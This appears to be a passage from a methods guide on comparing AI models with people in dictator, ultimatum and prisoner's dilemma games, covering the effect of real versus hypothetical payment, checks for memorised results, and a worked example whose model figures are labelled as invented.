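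Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, found no such effect with £1. Their 1,195 British participants gave about 42% on average, whether the experimenters paid everyone, one person in ten or nobody. In a second experiment, 308 people divided £5. They gave 31.4% when everyone was paid, 42.4% when one person in ten was paid and 41.1% when nobody was. Brañas-Garza and colleagues think £1 was too little for participants to treat as real money. They may be right, but the two experiments also took place four years apart, with participants whose average ages were 32 and 45. Amir and colleagues also did find an effect with $1.

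Payment can also change the distribution of gifts without changing the average. In the £1 experiment, equal splits were 6 to 10 percentage points more common with hypothetical money, mainly because fewer people gave everything. *Imagine being a nice guy* similarly reports that even small real payments reduced equal choices and increased both spiteful and generous ones. Amir and colleagues, by contrast, found that gifts varied more without payment. In either case, a model that always gives half is less unusual compared with people who have little or nothing at stake. More than 60% of participants in the £1 experiment gave exactly half.

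Engel's meta-analysis found no clear effect of payment, but a re-analysis of his corrected data that separated the three dictator procedures found one. In *Pay a lot to a few instead of a bit to all!*, Mitani and Hanaki (2025) conclude that most individual studies found less generosity with real money. They also ran an experiment in which 1,341 people in Japan could donate to UNICEF. The table shows the average share donated.

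| Sum | Hypothetical | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yen (about $1 in buying power) | 37% | 34% (everyone paid) |
| 1,000 yen | 30% | 18% (everyone paid) |
| 2,000 yen | 20% | 24% (5% chance of payment) |
| 10,000 yen | 16% | 23% (1% chance of payment) |

With a stake of 1,000 yen, real money lowered donations by 12 points. With a stake of 10,000 yen, people with a small chance of payment gave more than those with none. A tester therefore can't correct for the missing money by subtracting a fixed number from a model's donations.

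The people in the hypothetical column, like a model, earned nothing. They gave UNICEF a smaller share as the imaginary sum grew, whereas Gemini, in the experiment by Einwiller and colleagues, gave a larger share as the sum grew. So the lack of payment alone doesn't explain why Gemini reacts differently from people, although the comparison is imperfect because UNICEF is a charity.

A human comparison group also has to understand that the money is imaginary. Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave 299 people one of three versions of the instructions and asked how likely a real payment was. Only 10% of those asked to imagine the situation were sure that nobody would be paid, and fewer than 30% of those told that payments were "hypothetical" were sure. When the instructions said outright that the money was not real, 70% were sure. This last group gave 41% on average, compared with 33% in the "hypothetical"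 group. One of Einwiller and colleagues' prompts begins with "Assume, you have", and many people who read that might still expect money.

### Answers recalled from published experiments

Researchers reword exam questions to check whether an AI model has memorised the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but by only 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history. The subjects with large drops were mostly those with more questions found on the web, which supports memorisation as the cause.

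Disguising a game with a new cover story works less well for fairness games because they have no correct answer. The new story may justify a different division of the money, just as people give more to a recipient who seems deserving. If the model's choices stay the same, it may have a stable way of dividing money, or it may have recognised the game despite the disguise.

Bin Tareaf compared four versions of each game: the original, a disguised version with the same payoffs, a disguised version with shifted numbers, and a version with reversed incentives, in which the published human result no longer paid. The last version is the most informative, but only for decisions where memory and incentives lead to different choices. When refusing an ultimatum offer earned 40 points, a model following the incentive would refuse an offer of 20 and accept one of 45. So would a model that had memorised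 a human cutoff of about 30. The two would differ only on offers between 30 and 40, which the first would refuse and the second would accept. Seven of the first nine models never received one in that range, because the same model also made the offers. Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed series of offers.

His clearest evidence of recall comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that made cooperation the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in the usual game because the other player can no longer retaliate, but here it only lost points. Three of ten models defected in the last round.

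Bin Tareaf also found a case where apparent recall had another cause. In a game where agents had to agree on a name, six models agreed so quickly that he first thought they were reproducing a known result. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, most models still agreed but took more rounds. A tester who suspects recall should therefore also vary the layout of the prompt.

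### A worked example

Suppose a tester uses ten wordings and finds that a model gives an average of 45% in the dictator game and offers an average of 48% in the ultimatum game, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. The model's figures are invented, while the human ones come from the studies above.

| | Model (invented) | Meta-analyses | People playing for up to $1 | People playing for nothing |
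|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator gift | 45% | 28% | 33.2% | 43.8% |
| Ultimatum offer | 48% | 40% | 49.7% | 46.1% |
| Gap (points) | 3 | 12 | 16.5 | 2.3 |

The model's gift in the dictator game is far above the average in the meta-analyses and near the top of the range for human studies, while its offer in the ultimatum game is ordinary. Compared with people who played without real money at stake, the model isn't unusually generous in either game.

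However, the tester has not shown that the AI agent matches those people. If individual gifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 1.2-point difference in dictator gifts has a standard error of about 3.6 points and a 90% confidence interval from −4.7 to 7.1. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends beyond a 5-point margin for treating the two as equivalent.

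The 95% interval for the model's gap runs from about −4 to 10 points, so the gap is probably smaller than the 12 points in the meta-analyses. The tester can conclude that the threat of refusal makes little difference to this model. But people who played for no money had an equally small gap, so the tester can't conclude that the model differs from people in this respect, or that it shares out of fairness while people share out of fear of refusal.

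The tester can't infer the agent's motive from the levels or the gap. The dictator gift does rule out an agent that only tries to maximise its own payment in the game as described. But the same figures could come from an agent that wants equal outcomes or from one that repeats the familiar advice to split the money in half. The tester could tell these two apart by also giving the recipient $10 at the start. An agent that wants equal outcomes would then give nothing, while one that repeats the advice would still give $5, leaving itself with $5 and the recipient with $15.

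To measure how much the agent would sacrifice for fairness, the tester would have to make sharing use up something the agent needs for a task, such as a limited budget for completing a user's order. She would also need people to do the same task with the same budget.
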